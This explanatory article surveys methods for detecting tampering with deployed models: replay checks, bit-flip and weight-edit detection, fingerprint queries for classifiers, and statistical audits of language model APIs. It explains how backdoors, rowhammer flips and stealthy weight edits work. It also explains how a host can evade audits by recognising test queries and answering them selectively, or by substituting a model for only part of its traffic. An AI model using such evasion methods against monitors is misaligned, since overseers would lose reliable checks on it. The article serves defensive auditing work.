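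If the model is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input, a single mismatch shows that something in the computation has changed. The company has to keep the conditions the same, though. If the model stores information from earlier inputs, the company has to clear it before each replay. A routine update to the framework may also change the last digits of the outputs.

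If the replay matches but accuracy has fallen, the likely causes are drift and faulty input data, though tampering is still possible. The replay will miss a backdoor unless one of the stored inputs contains its trigger, and it won't reveal a flaw that was already present when the company recorded the answers. A malicious container could also recognise the replay and return the original model's answers, so the company should keep the inputs secret and mix them with ordinary requests.

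In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) measured how well a replay detects flipped bits in language models. They gave the model a fixed text, had it produce one token (a word or part of a word), and compared the numbers from the final layer with a stored copy. They tested ten models, flipping a random bit 500,000 times in each. With a 200-token text, the replay detected 91 to 99.8 percent of the flips across the models. Running it after every response added 1 to 7.7 percent to the running time. With a single-token text, it detected only 8 to 48 percent, probably because such a short input uses less of the model.

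The missed flips were mostly in the least significant digits of the weights and did not meaningfully affect how well the models predicted text. The replay also caught every trial of two published attacks that flip 5 to 25 chosen bits, though Tahmasivand and colleagues tested these attacks on only one model.

These results require access to the numbers inside the model. A small change in those numbers often leaves the chosen word the same, so a customer who sees only the text would detect fewer flips. A forecasting model is easier to check from outside because it outputs a number, provided the container doesn't round it.

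Large language models are often not perfectly deterministic in practice. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replay prompts on a trusted server and find that even harmless numerical differences change some of the words in the output. A single mismatch therefore proves little, so the operator needs a rule for how many to tolerate.

### How many mismatches should raise an alarm

Suppose, for illustration, that the phone company compares the container with its baseline in 20 intervals. An intact model shows a mismatch by chance in 1 percent of intervals, and a tampered model shows one in 20 percent of them.

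If a single mismatch raises the alarm, the probability of a false alarm is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18 percent. The company can reduce this by requiring more mismatches, but it will then miss more tampering.

| Mismatches required in 20 intervals | Intact model raises an alarm | Tampered model raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 99% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 93% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 79% |

Whether the company should give up 20 percentage points of detection to avoid nearly all false alarms depends on how common tampering is and how harmful each kind of error is.

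The calculation assumes that a mismatch in one interval doesn't make a mismatch in the next more likely, but real disturbances tend to last. If harmless mismatches still affect 1 percent of intervals but always come in runs of three, because a maintenance job takes that long, the three-mismatch rule gives a false alarm about 6 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent.

Tampering can follow a pattern too. If each interval is an hour and the container copies data only at three in the morning, 20 consecutive intervals can never contain more than one mismatch, so the rule requiring three would never catch it. The company should set a separate rule for each kind of evidence. A connection to an unlisted address should raise an alarm the first time, since an intact container should almost never make one. An alarm for a brief rise in processor use can wait for confirmation.

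Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use a running score instead of a fixed count. In a simple version with the rates above, the score starts at 1. Each mismatch multiplies it by 20, because a mismatch is 20 times as likely with a tampered model as with an intact one (0.20 / 0.01). Each match multiplies it by 0.81 (0.80 / 0.99). Two mismatches and six matches in the first eight intervals bring the score to about 111.

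If the company raises an alarm when the score reaches 100, the probability that an intact model ever triggers one is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring continues. This holds only if the rate of harmless mismatches stays as low as the company measured beforehand. A long quiet period also pushes this simple score close to zero, so the score would react slowly to tampering that began months later. The company could restart the score periodically, but each restart brings a new 1 percent risk of a false alarm.

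### Catching altered weights while the model runs

Checking the model file does not rule out changes made after the model has loaded. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first rowhammer attack on NVIDIA GPU memory. The attack flipped bits in memory, which reduced the accuracy of models by up to 80 percent.

The most direct defence is to check the weights in memory repeatedly, but this takes time. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, note that an ordinary processor can take several minutes to compute a digital fingerprint of a 100-gigabyte model, and that somebody could alter the model between the check and its use. They propose computing the fingerprint on the graphics processor that runs the model. *SILK* (2026) builds small check codes into the weights so that a chip can check the weights each time it reads them. On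 a small language model, this added 0.41 percent to the time needed to read all the weights, but it requires extra circuitry.

Another approach, *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), looks for the effects of a change inside the network. It records statistics of each layer's outputs in the intact model, such as their average and the share that are close to zero, and uses a classifier trained on intact and attacked models to detect deviations. In image models, it detected a single random flip with 91 percent accuracy and eight flips with 97 percent, and it wrongly flagged intact models 3 to 4 percent of the time. For language models, accuracy ranged from 74 to 95 percent. Flips in the less significant digits were harder to detect, with 70 to 75 percent accuracy and 10 to 15 percent false positives.

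Unlike a replay, this method monitors the model on live inputs, so it can respond during normal use. However, unusual inputs also change what happens inside the layers. Rahaman and colleagues leave the effect of harmless drift to future work, so their false alarm rates may understate the rate on a network whose traffic keeps changing. They also measured detection with the monitoring circuits simulated in software.

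Attackers can make deliberate edits as well as flip bits. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) of the security company Stealthium demonstrated such an edit on a small language model. A malicious software library changed the model's answer about the moon landing by rewriting weights in the graphics processor's memory. The model file on disk stayed the same, and the edit involved no file access that ordinary security software could have detected. Stealthium's sensor detected it by tracing each operation on the graphics processor back to the code that requested it. This is one laboratory demonstration by a company that sells the sensor, so it is much weaker evidence than the half-million trials per model behind *LM-Fix*.

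A replay might catch such an edit too. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that the technique, rank-one model editing, replaces a weight matrix W with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. For an input x to that layer, the edit changes the output by u times the number vᵀx, which is rarely exactly zero. The edit should therefore slightly change the values inside the model even on an unrelated question, unless rounding removes the difference. The visible answer could easily stay the same, so an operator who sees only text would probably have to ask about the moon landing to detect the edit.

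## Testing a classifier with chosen questions

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Many services return only the most probable class, called the top-1 label, which makes an altered model harder to notice from outside. For example, a car maker might rent cloud servers to run its traffic-sign classifier. If the intact model gives a photograph a 97 percent probability of showing a stop sign and an altered model gives it 80 percent, both return "stop", and the car maker sees no difference.

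The car maker has its own copy of the model, so it can look for pictures whose labels are likely to change if the model is altered even slightly. Before deployment, it records the intact model's labels for these fingerprint queries. Later, the car maker or a verifier sends the same pictures to the cloud service and counts the labels that differ. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, since tests for language models must handle longer and more variable answers.

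### How many questions to ask

Suppose an altered model changes its answer to each query with probability p, and the changes are independent of one another. The probability that all n answers match the recorded ones is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one change is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) gives the number of queries an owner needs to detect an alteration. If each query independently reveals the alteration with probability p, the owner needs at least ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p) queries to detect it with probability c.

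Hoque and colleagues measured p on their 270 altered classifiers. Labels changed 7.095 percent of the time for ordinary pictures and 29.35 percent of the time for pictures chosen by a method called PublicCheck. By the formula, the owner needs 41 ordinary pictures or 9 PublicCheck queries for a 95 percent chance of detecting the alteration. If the host sends only a tenth of its requests to the altered model, the PublicCheck rate falls to about 2.9 percent per query and the owner needs 101 queries.

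The real number also depends on the alteration. Suppose half of all alterations change 58 percent of the answers and the other half change 0.7 percent. The average is still 29.35 percent, but nine queries would expose almost all of the first group and only 6 percent of the second. Overall, they would detect 53 percent of the alterations instead of 95 percent.

### Sensitive samples

He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), look for inputs whose outputs depend as strongly as possible on the weights. Let W be the weights, x the input and f(W, x) the model's list of outputs, one for each class. If somebody changes the weights by Δw, the owner would like to have asked about the x that maximises

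‖f(W + Δw, x) − f(W, x)‖²,

which is the sum of the squared changes in the outputs.

The owner does not know Δw in advance. For a small alteration, though, the change in the output for class i is approximately

(∂f_i/∂W) · Δw.

The gradient ∂f_i/∂W lists how much that output would change per unit change in each weight. The size of the actual change depends on the length of the gradient and on the angle between it and Δw. If the alteration is equally likely to point in any direction, the expected squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. He and colleagues therefore define the sensitivity of an input as

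S(x) = Σ ‖∂f_i/∂W‖², summed over all classes i,

and search for the x that makes S as large as possible.

A model with one weight shows why this works. If the output is w times x, its gradient with respect to w is x. Changing w from 0.9 to 0.72 changes the output by 1.8 when x is 10 and by 18 when x is 100, so the larger input is the better test.

To make a sensitive sample, the owner starts with a natural picture and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase S. The pixel values must stay valid, and the search stops before the picture differs too much from the original. Zecheng He and colleagues counted only the weights in the last layer because they expected every existing attack to change that layer.

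One sample picture can miss an alteration. If a neuron (one of the network's small computing units) outputs zero for that sample, changing the weights that carry its output forward has no effect on the answer. The owner therefore generates a large pool of samples, picks the one that activates the most neurons, and then repeatedly adds the sample that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

He and colleagues tested the method on a face recogniser with a backdoor triggered by a particular pair of glasses, two traffic-sign models that attackers had trained to misread stop signs, and an image classifier compressed to a quarter of its size. They counted a detection when at least one top-1 label changed.

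A single sensitive sample missed the backdoor 5.9 percent of the time and the compression 48.9 percent of the time. With three samples, the miss rate was at most 0.01 percent for the backdoor and the two stop-sign attacks. Reducing the miss rate for the compressed model to 0.04 percent took eight samples. For one of the stop-sign attacks, three sensitive samples were as effective as 309 ordinary pictures.

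One sample missed the compression 48.9 percent of the time, and two samples missed it 15.6 percent of the time. If the two samples had been independent, they would have missed it 23.9 percent of the time (0.489 squared). The lower rate is probably due to choosing samples that activate different neurons, so the independence formula can overestimate how often a well-chosen set misses a change.

The very low miss rates come from 10,000 repetitions that appear to have varied the samples but not the alteration. These rates are good evidence about those four altered models but much weaker evidence about tampering in general.

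More detailed answers make tampering much easier to detect. When the face recogniser also returned its probabilities to two decimal places, one sample was enough to detect the backdoor every time.

He and colleagues also tested an attacker who generates their own sensitive samples and retrains the altered model to answer them correctly. The extra training moved the model further from the original, which made the alteration easier to detect. For one of the stop-sign attacks, the miss rate with a single sample fell from 12.3 to 4.8 percent.

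They claim zero false positives because the intact model is deterministic. However, the host's hardware or software may change the last digits of the model's computed values. This rarely matters for an ordinary picture, but a picture chosen because tiny changes affect its label could get a different label even when the model is intact. The owner should first run its intact copy on several ordinary hardware and software configurations and drop any query that gives different answers.

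### Questions near a decision boundary

A classifier's outputs can change a lot without changing the label. Le Merrer and Trédan address this problem using the decision boundary, the set of inputs for which two classes tie for the highest score. Altering the weights moves the boundary slightly, and inputs that were already close to it are the most likely to end up on the other side.

They tried three ways of finding such inputs. The first makes pictures from random black and white pixels. These look nothing like the training data, so training has done little to set the boundary between labels near them, and that boundary moves easily. The second adds small random changes to every weight in a copy of the model and keeps the test pictures whose labels change. The third adjusts real pictures just enough to move them across the boundary.

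The main experiments used three small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each altered by quantization, setting small weights to zero, further training, and embedding a watermark (a hidden mark of ownership). Fewer than 2 percent of ordinary test pictures changed label. Pictures pushed just over the boundary changed label most often on average, and up to 86 percent of them did so. In a separate test with a backdoored network, about 45 percent of the random-pixel pictures changed label, compared with 5 percent of ordinary ones.

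Le Merrer and Trédan then tested the weight-change method on five larger networks with 4 million to 144 million weights. The method's pictures changed label up to 15 times as often as ordinary ones.

They also looked for the smallest alteration they could detect by gradually zeroing more of one digit network's small weights. At one low level of zeroing, the network's accuracy changed slightly, but none of the 100 stored queries changed label. At an even lower level, the altered weights left accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures unchanged. If two models give the same label to every possible input, no number of label-only queries can tell them apart, although comparing their weights would.

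*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) is designed to let customers run the check too. The developer gives its model and a sample of encrypted training data to an independent verification server. The server produces fingerprint queries with the correct labels, and any user of the cloud service can buy a few and send them. Each set is used only once so that a host cannot prepare for queries it has already seen.

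PublicCheck uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. The server adds noise to the code until the classifier gives the rebuilt picture a different label. It then generates many more pictures with about that much noise, so that they fall on both sides of the boundary between the labels, and keeps those that look natural. The server needs only the classifier's answers, not its weights.

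Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of backdoor attack, and pruning that removed 15 to 24 percent of the weights, on models that classified digits, everyday objects and faces. Two PublicCheck queries detected at least 93 percent of the backdoor attacks, and five detected every attack and every pruned model. For one pruned model, the detection rate was 98 percent with two PublicCheck queries, 84 percent with two sensitive samples and less than 10 percent with two random pictures.

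Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, doubt that generating queries without the weights is much of an advantage. The owner already has the weights and can give the finished queries to a trusted third party. If the third party instead generates queries from a model it cannot inspect, someone may already have altered that model, which would make the recorded answers wrong.

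### Later methods

Bai, He and colleagues choose queries on which several classes tie, rather than two. If an alteration randomly disturbs the scores of exactly tied classes, the original winner loses about half the time when two are tied and about nine times out of ten when ten are tied. They make a similar argument using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is ln 2 for two tied classes and ln 10 for ten. They assume that tampering is equally likely to move the boundary in any direction, but an attacker with a particular goal will usually favour some directions.

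Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, look for places where the boundary is also steep. Their queries make the leading classes' raw scores nearly equal but as large as possible. If two scores are 10.05 and 10, cutting the first by 1 percent lowers it to 9.95, and the label changes. If they are 2.05 and 2, the same cut lowers the first only to about 2.03, and the label stays the same. The model outputs the same probabilities in both cases, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

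*Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents MiSentry, a method in which the owner makes altered copies of its model as examples of tampering, then searches for pictures on which the copies disagree most with the original. To make the queries less conspicuous, the search also keeps the model's uncertainty within a range typical of ordinary pictures. The owner has to guess which alterations to include. The group's test kit, described in Ecosyste.ms' *BIV Benchmark*, covers many kinds, including poisoning the training data, removing learned knowledge, and training a new model to imitate the old one.

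In the SDBF team's own tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a single SDBF query detected 91 to 96 percent of altered models, depending on the type of alteration. MiSentry detected 85 to 94 percent, and sensitive samples 35 to 91 percent. Hoque and colleagues found much lower rates when they compared the methods on three network designs and three sets of pictures. The table shows how often a query's label changed.

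| Alteration | Ordinary pictures | Sensitive samples | PublicCheck | MiSentry | SDBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer | 0.24% | 0.01% | 2.46% | 0.50% | 21.36% |
| Targeted attack | 0.86% | 18.88% | 5.61% | 4.48% | 18.95% |
| Backdoor | 6.44% | 30.61% | 49.76% | 38.71% | 79.42% |
| Bit flips | 2.33% | 0.03% | 25.74% | 10.02% | 48.01% |
| Quantization | 21.09% | 18.76% | 51.72% | 43.02% | 66.39% |
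| Pruning | 11.61% | 9.68% | 40.84% | 28.06% | 62.04% |
| Average | 7.095% | 12.99% | 29.35% | 20.80% | 49.36% |

The gap is partly due to how the models were altered. Hoque and colleagues stopped retraining the last layer as soon as one test prediction changed, or after 5,000 steps, so many of those models were very close to the originals. They also wrote their own versions of SDBF and MiSentry, which may not perform exactly like the original methods. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how much the model was changed.

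Sensitive samples did worse than ordinary pictures on four of the six alterations. The search that produces them looks for inputs whose outputs change a lot, but not for inputs where the top classes have nearly equal probabilities, so the top class often stays the same. If the probabilities were visible, as they were in the 2019 tests, the same samples would probably do much better.

### Why sensitive questions stand out

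All these methods try to produce queries that look natural, and their developers often judge this by how the pictures look to people or how similar they are to the originals. A host has the weights, so it can also judge a query by what happens inside the network when the query arrives.

Hoque and colleagues proved that some of this evidence is unavoidable. Let T be a probability distribution over possible alterations. For each input x, let s(x) be the probability that an alteration drawn from T changes the model's label for x. Let Δ be the average of s(x) over fingerprint queries minus its average over ordinary inputs. If alterations change the labels of fingerprint queries 60 percent of the time and those of ordinary inputs 10 percent of the time, Δ is 0.5.

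The theorem concerns the total variation distance, or TV, between the two kinds of input. TV is the largest possible difference between the share of fingerprint queries and the share of ordinary inputs that fall in the same set. It is 0 if the two kinds have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. The theorem states that

TV ≥ |Δ|.

The proof uses P_F(x) and P_G(x), the probabilities of input x among fingerprint queries and ordinary inputs. Δ is the sum of s(x) × (P_F(x) − P_G(x)) over all inputs. Since s(x) is between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when s(x) is 1 where P_F(x) > P_G(x) and 0 everywhere else. The sum then equals TV, so Δ is at most TV. Swapping the two kinds of input shows that Δ is at least −TV.

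TV also determines how well anyone could tell fingerprint queries from ordinary inputs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fingerprint queries and the share of ordinary inputs that are identified correctly, so guessing scores 50 percent. The best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, which is therefore at least (1 + |Δ|)/2. If Δ is 0.5, someone could in principle reach 75 percent.

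In the experiments, Δ was 0.423 for SDBF, 0.223 for PublicCheck, 0.137 for MiSentry and 0.059 for sensitive samples. For these values, the theorem guarantees balanced accuracies of only 71, 61, 57 and 53 percent. Hoque and colleagues achieved between 95.6 and 100 percent when the host knew which method the owner was using. Sensitive samples had the smallest Δ but were among the easiest to recognise. Most of the practical problem therefore comes from traces the methods leave in the pictures they make. The theorem allows queries that are much harder to recognise, provided they are only moderately sensitive.

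### The cost of selective answering

A host could keep a copy of the original model and use it to answer any query it recognises as a test. In that case, a fingerprint query can reveal that the deployed model was altered only if the host fails to recognise the query and the altered model gives it a different label from the original.

Hoque and colleagues calculated how many queries an owner would need for a 95 percent chance of seeing ten changed answers. Without selective answering, an owner using PublicCheck would need about 50. The next table shows the results when the host knows the method.

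| Queries | Share the host recognises | Answers that still change | Queries needed for ten changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 1.2% (wrongly) | 7.0% | 221 |
| MiSentry | 96.1% | 0.61% | 2,589 |
| PublicCheck | 98.1% | 0.38% | 4,082 |
| Sensitive samples | 99.8% | 0.01% | 151,400 |
| SDBF | 100% | None seen | At least 708,000 |

SDBF was the most sensitive of the four methods before the host intervened, when nearly half of its queries got different answers from an altered model. Afterwards it was the least useful, because none of its queries exposed an altered model. MiSentry performed best of the four, but it still needed more than ten times as many queries as testing with ordinary pictures.

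An owner would need more MiSentry queries than ordinary pictures even when looking for just one changed answer instead of ten. In that case, the query formula gives 493 MiSentry queries or 42 ordinary pictures.

The queries that escaped recognition were also less sensitive than average. If recognition were unrelated to sensitivity, 0.55 percent of PublicCheck's answers should still have changed, but only 0.38 percent did. An owner who sends more queries to make up for the ones the host recognises will therefore need more than if the two were unrelated.

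Keeping the method secret helps in some cases. When the host had prepared for four other methods but not for the one in use, it recognised 54 percent of PublicCheck's queries and 66 percent of MiSentry's. It still recognised at least 98 percent of sensitive samples and SDBF queries.

Fingerprints kept their clearest advantage over ordinary pictures when the host had prepared only for MiSentry but received PublicCheck queries. The host recognised 25 percent of them, so the owner needed 66 queries for ten changes, compared with 221 ordinary pictures. An owner cannot rely on such a mismatch, because the methods are public and a host can prepare for several at once. Hoque and colleagues also ignored the timing of queries and the accounts that sent them, which a real host could consider.

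Fingerprint queries can still detect changes to a model when nobody has arranged for the service to answer selectively. A hardware fault involves no such arrangement, and an outsider who alters the weights in the cloud may have no control over the service's responses. PublicCheck can test for such cases with nine queries, but a result showing no change is not evidence that the host is honest.

### Less conspicuous questions

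To make the queries harder for the host to recognise, Hoque and colleagues first narrowed the range of uncertainty that MiSentry allows. On one model, this reduced the share of queries the host recognised from 95 to 72 percent, but the share of answers that changed also fell, from 26.8 to 17.6 percent.

They then designed MAZE, which also searches for disagreement between the original and altered copies, but accepts only pictures that look ordinary inside the network and are not too close to a decision boundary. The host recognised 60 percent of MAZE's queries, far fewer than with the older methods. Part of this improvement was artificial, because the search failed for about a quarter of the queries and left those pictures unchanged. The host recognised 76 percent of the pictures that MAZE did change.

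Those pictures also lost nearly all their extra sensitivity. Their labels changed 7.19 percent of the time, compared with 7.095 percent for ordinary pictures. Even if the host recognised none of the queries, an owner would need 216 of them to get ten changes, against 221 ordinary pictures.

An owner who suspects the host may therefore do better with a few hundred ordinary pictures, ideally fresh ones from the same source as normal traffic. That number is practical for most services, but the figure of 221 depends heavily on the mix of alterations. At the rates in the first table, observing ten changes would take about 1,800 ordinary pictures for the targeted attack and about 6,500 for the lightly retrained last layer.

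A backdoor could be even harder to find this way, because pictures without the trigger reveal it only if planting it also changed other answers. The backdoors in these experiments did change other answers, but an attacker who knew about such checks would try to avoid that. A host could also send all the owner's queries to the original model, and then no choice of pictures would reveal the change. To rule that out, the owner needs evidence that ties each answer to a particular model, such as a cryptographic proof of the computation.

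## Testing a language model behind an interface

A classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so one changed label is good evidence that something has changed. A language model's answers usually vary, so a customer who asks the same question twice may get two different replies even if the model is intact.

Suppose an insurance company (the operator) builds a customer service assistant on Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download its weights. The operator pays a cloud company (the host) to run the model and reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The operator wants to know whether the host is running Meta's weights or something cheaper.

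### Why an intact model's answers vary

A language model generates one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose the probabilities for the first word are 60 percent for "Yes", 30 percent for "Sure" and 10 percent for "No" at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100 percent, which gives about 78, 20 and 2 percent. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token. Many services also exclude unlikely tokens. A top-k setting keeps the k most probable tokens, and a top-p setting keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches p.

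Answers can vary even at temperature 0, because computers round their results. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, each sum of 100.4 rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the same chip may change the order when it processes more requests at once. The insurer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The effect is usually tiny, but if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

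A provider may also update a model legitimately, so the insurer can't treat every new answer as a fault. It has to test whether the service's answers, taken together, come from the same probability distribution as the intact model's.

### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a two-sample test for comparing an API with a reference model, such as Meta's weights running on the auditor's own computer. The auditor chooses some prompts and collects several answers to each from the reference, then collects the same number from the API with the same settings. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution.

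The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, padding the shorter answer so the lengths match. Answers to different prompts get a similarity of zero. If k(z, z′) is the similarity between answers z and z′, and there are N answers in each sample, the test statistic is

MMD = [Σ k(z, z′) within the reference + Σ k(z, z′) within the API] / (N(N − 1)) − 2 Σ k(z, z′) between the two / N².

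The sums within a sample leave out pairs that match an answer with itself. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is large when answers resemble others from their own source more than they resemble answers from the other source.

For example, suppose a model answers a question with a single word. The reference model outputs "yes" 80 percent of the time and "no" 20 percent, while the API returns each word half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Two API answers match with probability 0.5, as do a reference answer and an API answer. The MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.18. This equals the sum of the squared differences in each word's probability (0.3² + 0.3²).

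Because the similarity measure compares each position separately, it can miss differences. Suppose the reference answers "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, while the API splits its answers evenly between "red bus" and "blue car". Each word is as common in each position for the API as for the reference, so the MMD is zero even though the two never give the same answer. Comparing whole answers would reveal the difference, but long answers rarely repeat word for word, so it usually takes far more samples.

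### Finding the threshold by shuffling

Two samples from the same model will differ a little by chance, so the auditor needs to know how large the MMD must be to count as a difference. The permutation procedure finds out from the samples themselves:

1. Calculate the MMD between the reference answers and the API answers.
2. Put all the answers in one pool, shuffle them, and split the pool into two new samples of the original size.
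3. Calculate the MMD between the new samples.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times.
5. Find the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the original one. This share is the p-value.

If both sources have the same distribution, it doesn't matter which answers are labeled "API", and the original MMD should be typical of the shuffled results. If only 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce an MMD at least as large, the p-value is 0.012. An auditor who accepts a 5 percent false positive rate would report a difference, because 0.012 is below 0.05. Equivalently, the threshold is the MMD that only 5 percent of the shuffles exceed.

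An auditor who can easily run the reference can instead draw both samples from it many times and see how large the MMD gets. Gao and colleagues used this method for their main results. They repeated the experiments with shuffling on two models and found similar detection rates.

### What 250 answers can detect

In the main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article in one of five languages. They took 250 answers from each source, an average of ten per prompt, and cut each answer off at 50 tokens. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the test detected a median of 77.4 percent of the altered models.

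Results varied widely between models, which the median does not show. The table shows how often the test flagged three changes: a watermark (here a statistical pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text), quantization to 4 bits per weight, and quantization to 8 bits per weight.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
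| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test flagged the 8-bit version of Gemma-2 exactly as often as the intact one, so it could not detect that change at this sample size.

APIs often return plain text instead of tokens, and changes to a model are harder to detect by comparing characters. Gao and colleagues found that comparing characters lowered the detection rate for the 4-bit version of Llama-3 8B from 93 to 38 percent, but taking 50 answers per prompt instead of ten raised it to nearly 100 percent. Replacing the whole model was much easier to detect. Even when it compared characters and used only ten answers per prompt, the test caught every substitution except some between Llama models.

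The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It almost always detected a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 when the reference used 1, so a host that set the wrong temperature can fail as clearly as one that swapped the model.

### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by one of nine companies, without the companies' knowledge. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as faithful service, since providers commonly use either, and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both. They set the false positive rate at 1 percent, repeated each test on ten samples, and failed an endpoint if at least half the repeats showed a difference.

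Eleven endpoints failed. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity failed on all four models, Groq on two and Fireworks on one. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, chance would produce fewer than one failure on average. At the most expensive endpoint, the Wikipedia test cost 14 cents, and the longer tests on coding and general instructions cost 83 and 93 cents. At the cheapest endpoint, all three tests together cost under 2 cents.

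Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a difference did not always mean worse answers. Although Fireworks' Llama-3.1 8B failed the audit, it solved 68 percent of the coding problems, compared with 67 percent for the 32-bit reference.

A host could also pass the audit after altering the weights. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all four of its endpoints passed. When Gao and colleagues audited their own 8-bit copies, the test never flagged Llama-3 8B and flagged Llama-3.1 8B only 12 percent of the time. It flagged their 4-bit copies every time. They disclose that Liang is a co-founder of Together and state that the company did not learn of the research before publication.

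### When only some requests go elsewhere

A host can save money with less risk of detection by the two-sample test if it sends only part of its traffic to a cheaper model. In the yes-or-no example, suppose the API uses the altered model for 10 percent of requests and the intact one for the rest. The share of "yes" answers then falls from 80 percent to only 77 percent, and the MMD is 0.03² + 0.03², or 0.0018, a hundredth of its earlier value. In general, sending a share ε of requests to a substitute multiplies the MMD by ε². Random variation in the statistic is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so detecting a 10 percent substitution takes about 100 times as many answers as detecting a complete one.

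An answer that the intact model would never give is much more useful. For this case, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a simpler, approximate version of the query formula for classifiers:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq),

where δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitute and q is the probability that one of its answers gives it away. For a 5 percent chance of a miss, a 10 percent share and a q of 30 percent, the auditor needs 100 queries. Halving the substitute's share only doubles the number.

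The formula is too optimistic if the intact model sometimes gives the same signal. In control runs that compared a 16-bit model with itself, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* found signals in up to 3 percent of queries. At a 3 percent rate, 100 queries to an intact service would produce about three signals, and 100 to the partly substituted service about six. Telling the two services apart with a 5 percent error rate in each direction takes about 600 queries. In the same experiments, an audit's ability to detect 4-bit weights depended on both the model and the questions.

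Selective answering is a risk here too, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes resistance to it one of three requirements for an audit, along with accuracy and few queries. In a rank-based test, the auditor scores the API's answer to a prompt and ranks that score among those of many answers from a trusted copy. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. If the API's answers repeatedly rank near the bottom, the models probably differ. The auditor can send each ordinary prompt just once, which looks more like normal use.

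Customers of closed models can't access the weights, so *Real Money, Fake Models* used the official service as the reference when it applied the two-sample test to three of the unofficial resellers. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. These results agreed with those of a separate fingerprinting method. The comparison assumes that the official service is a sound reference, and the paper warns that passing the test does not guarantee that a reseller is serving the model it claims to.

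### Using probabilities and random seeds

Some APIs return the log probability of each token, which is the natural logarithm of the probability with which the software sampled it. Log probabilities contain far more information than the text alone. Suppose an update lowers the probability of one token from 90 to 88 percent. An auditor who sees only text would need about 3,800 answers from each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. The log probability would fall from −0.105 to −0.128, so an auditor who could see it would need only a few answers if rounding errors were small.

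*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applies this idea with a one-token prompt and a one-token answer, and averages over repeated requests to reduce the effect of rounding. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, at a fraction of the cost of tests on text. An operator could run it every hour and learn roughly when a service changed. The main obstacle is access, since only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities. A dishonest host could also fabricate the log probabilities.

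A cooperative host can make its answers easier to check by sharing the random seed, which determines all of the software's random draws. Suppose a draw is a number between 0 and 1, and the software writes "cat" if it is below 0.620 and "dog" otherwise. If the draw is 0.300, every honest server will write "cat", but if it is 0.6199, a small rounding difference could move the boundary and change the word to "dog". *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes this remaining variation as a probability distribution over tokens for a fixed seed. A verifier can use this distribution to separate tokens that rounding could explain from those it almost certainly could not.

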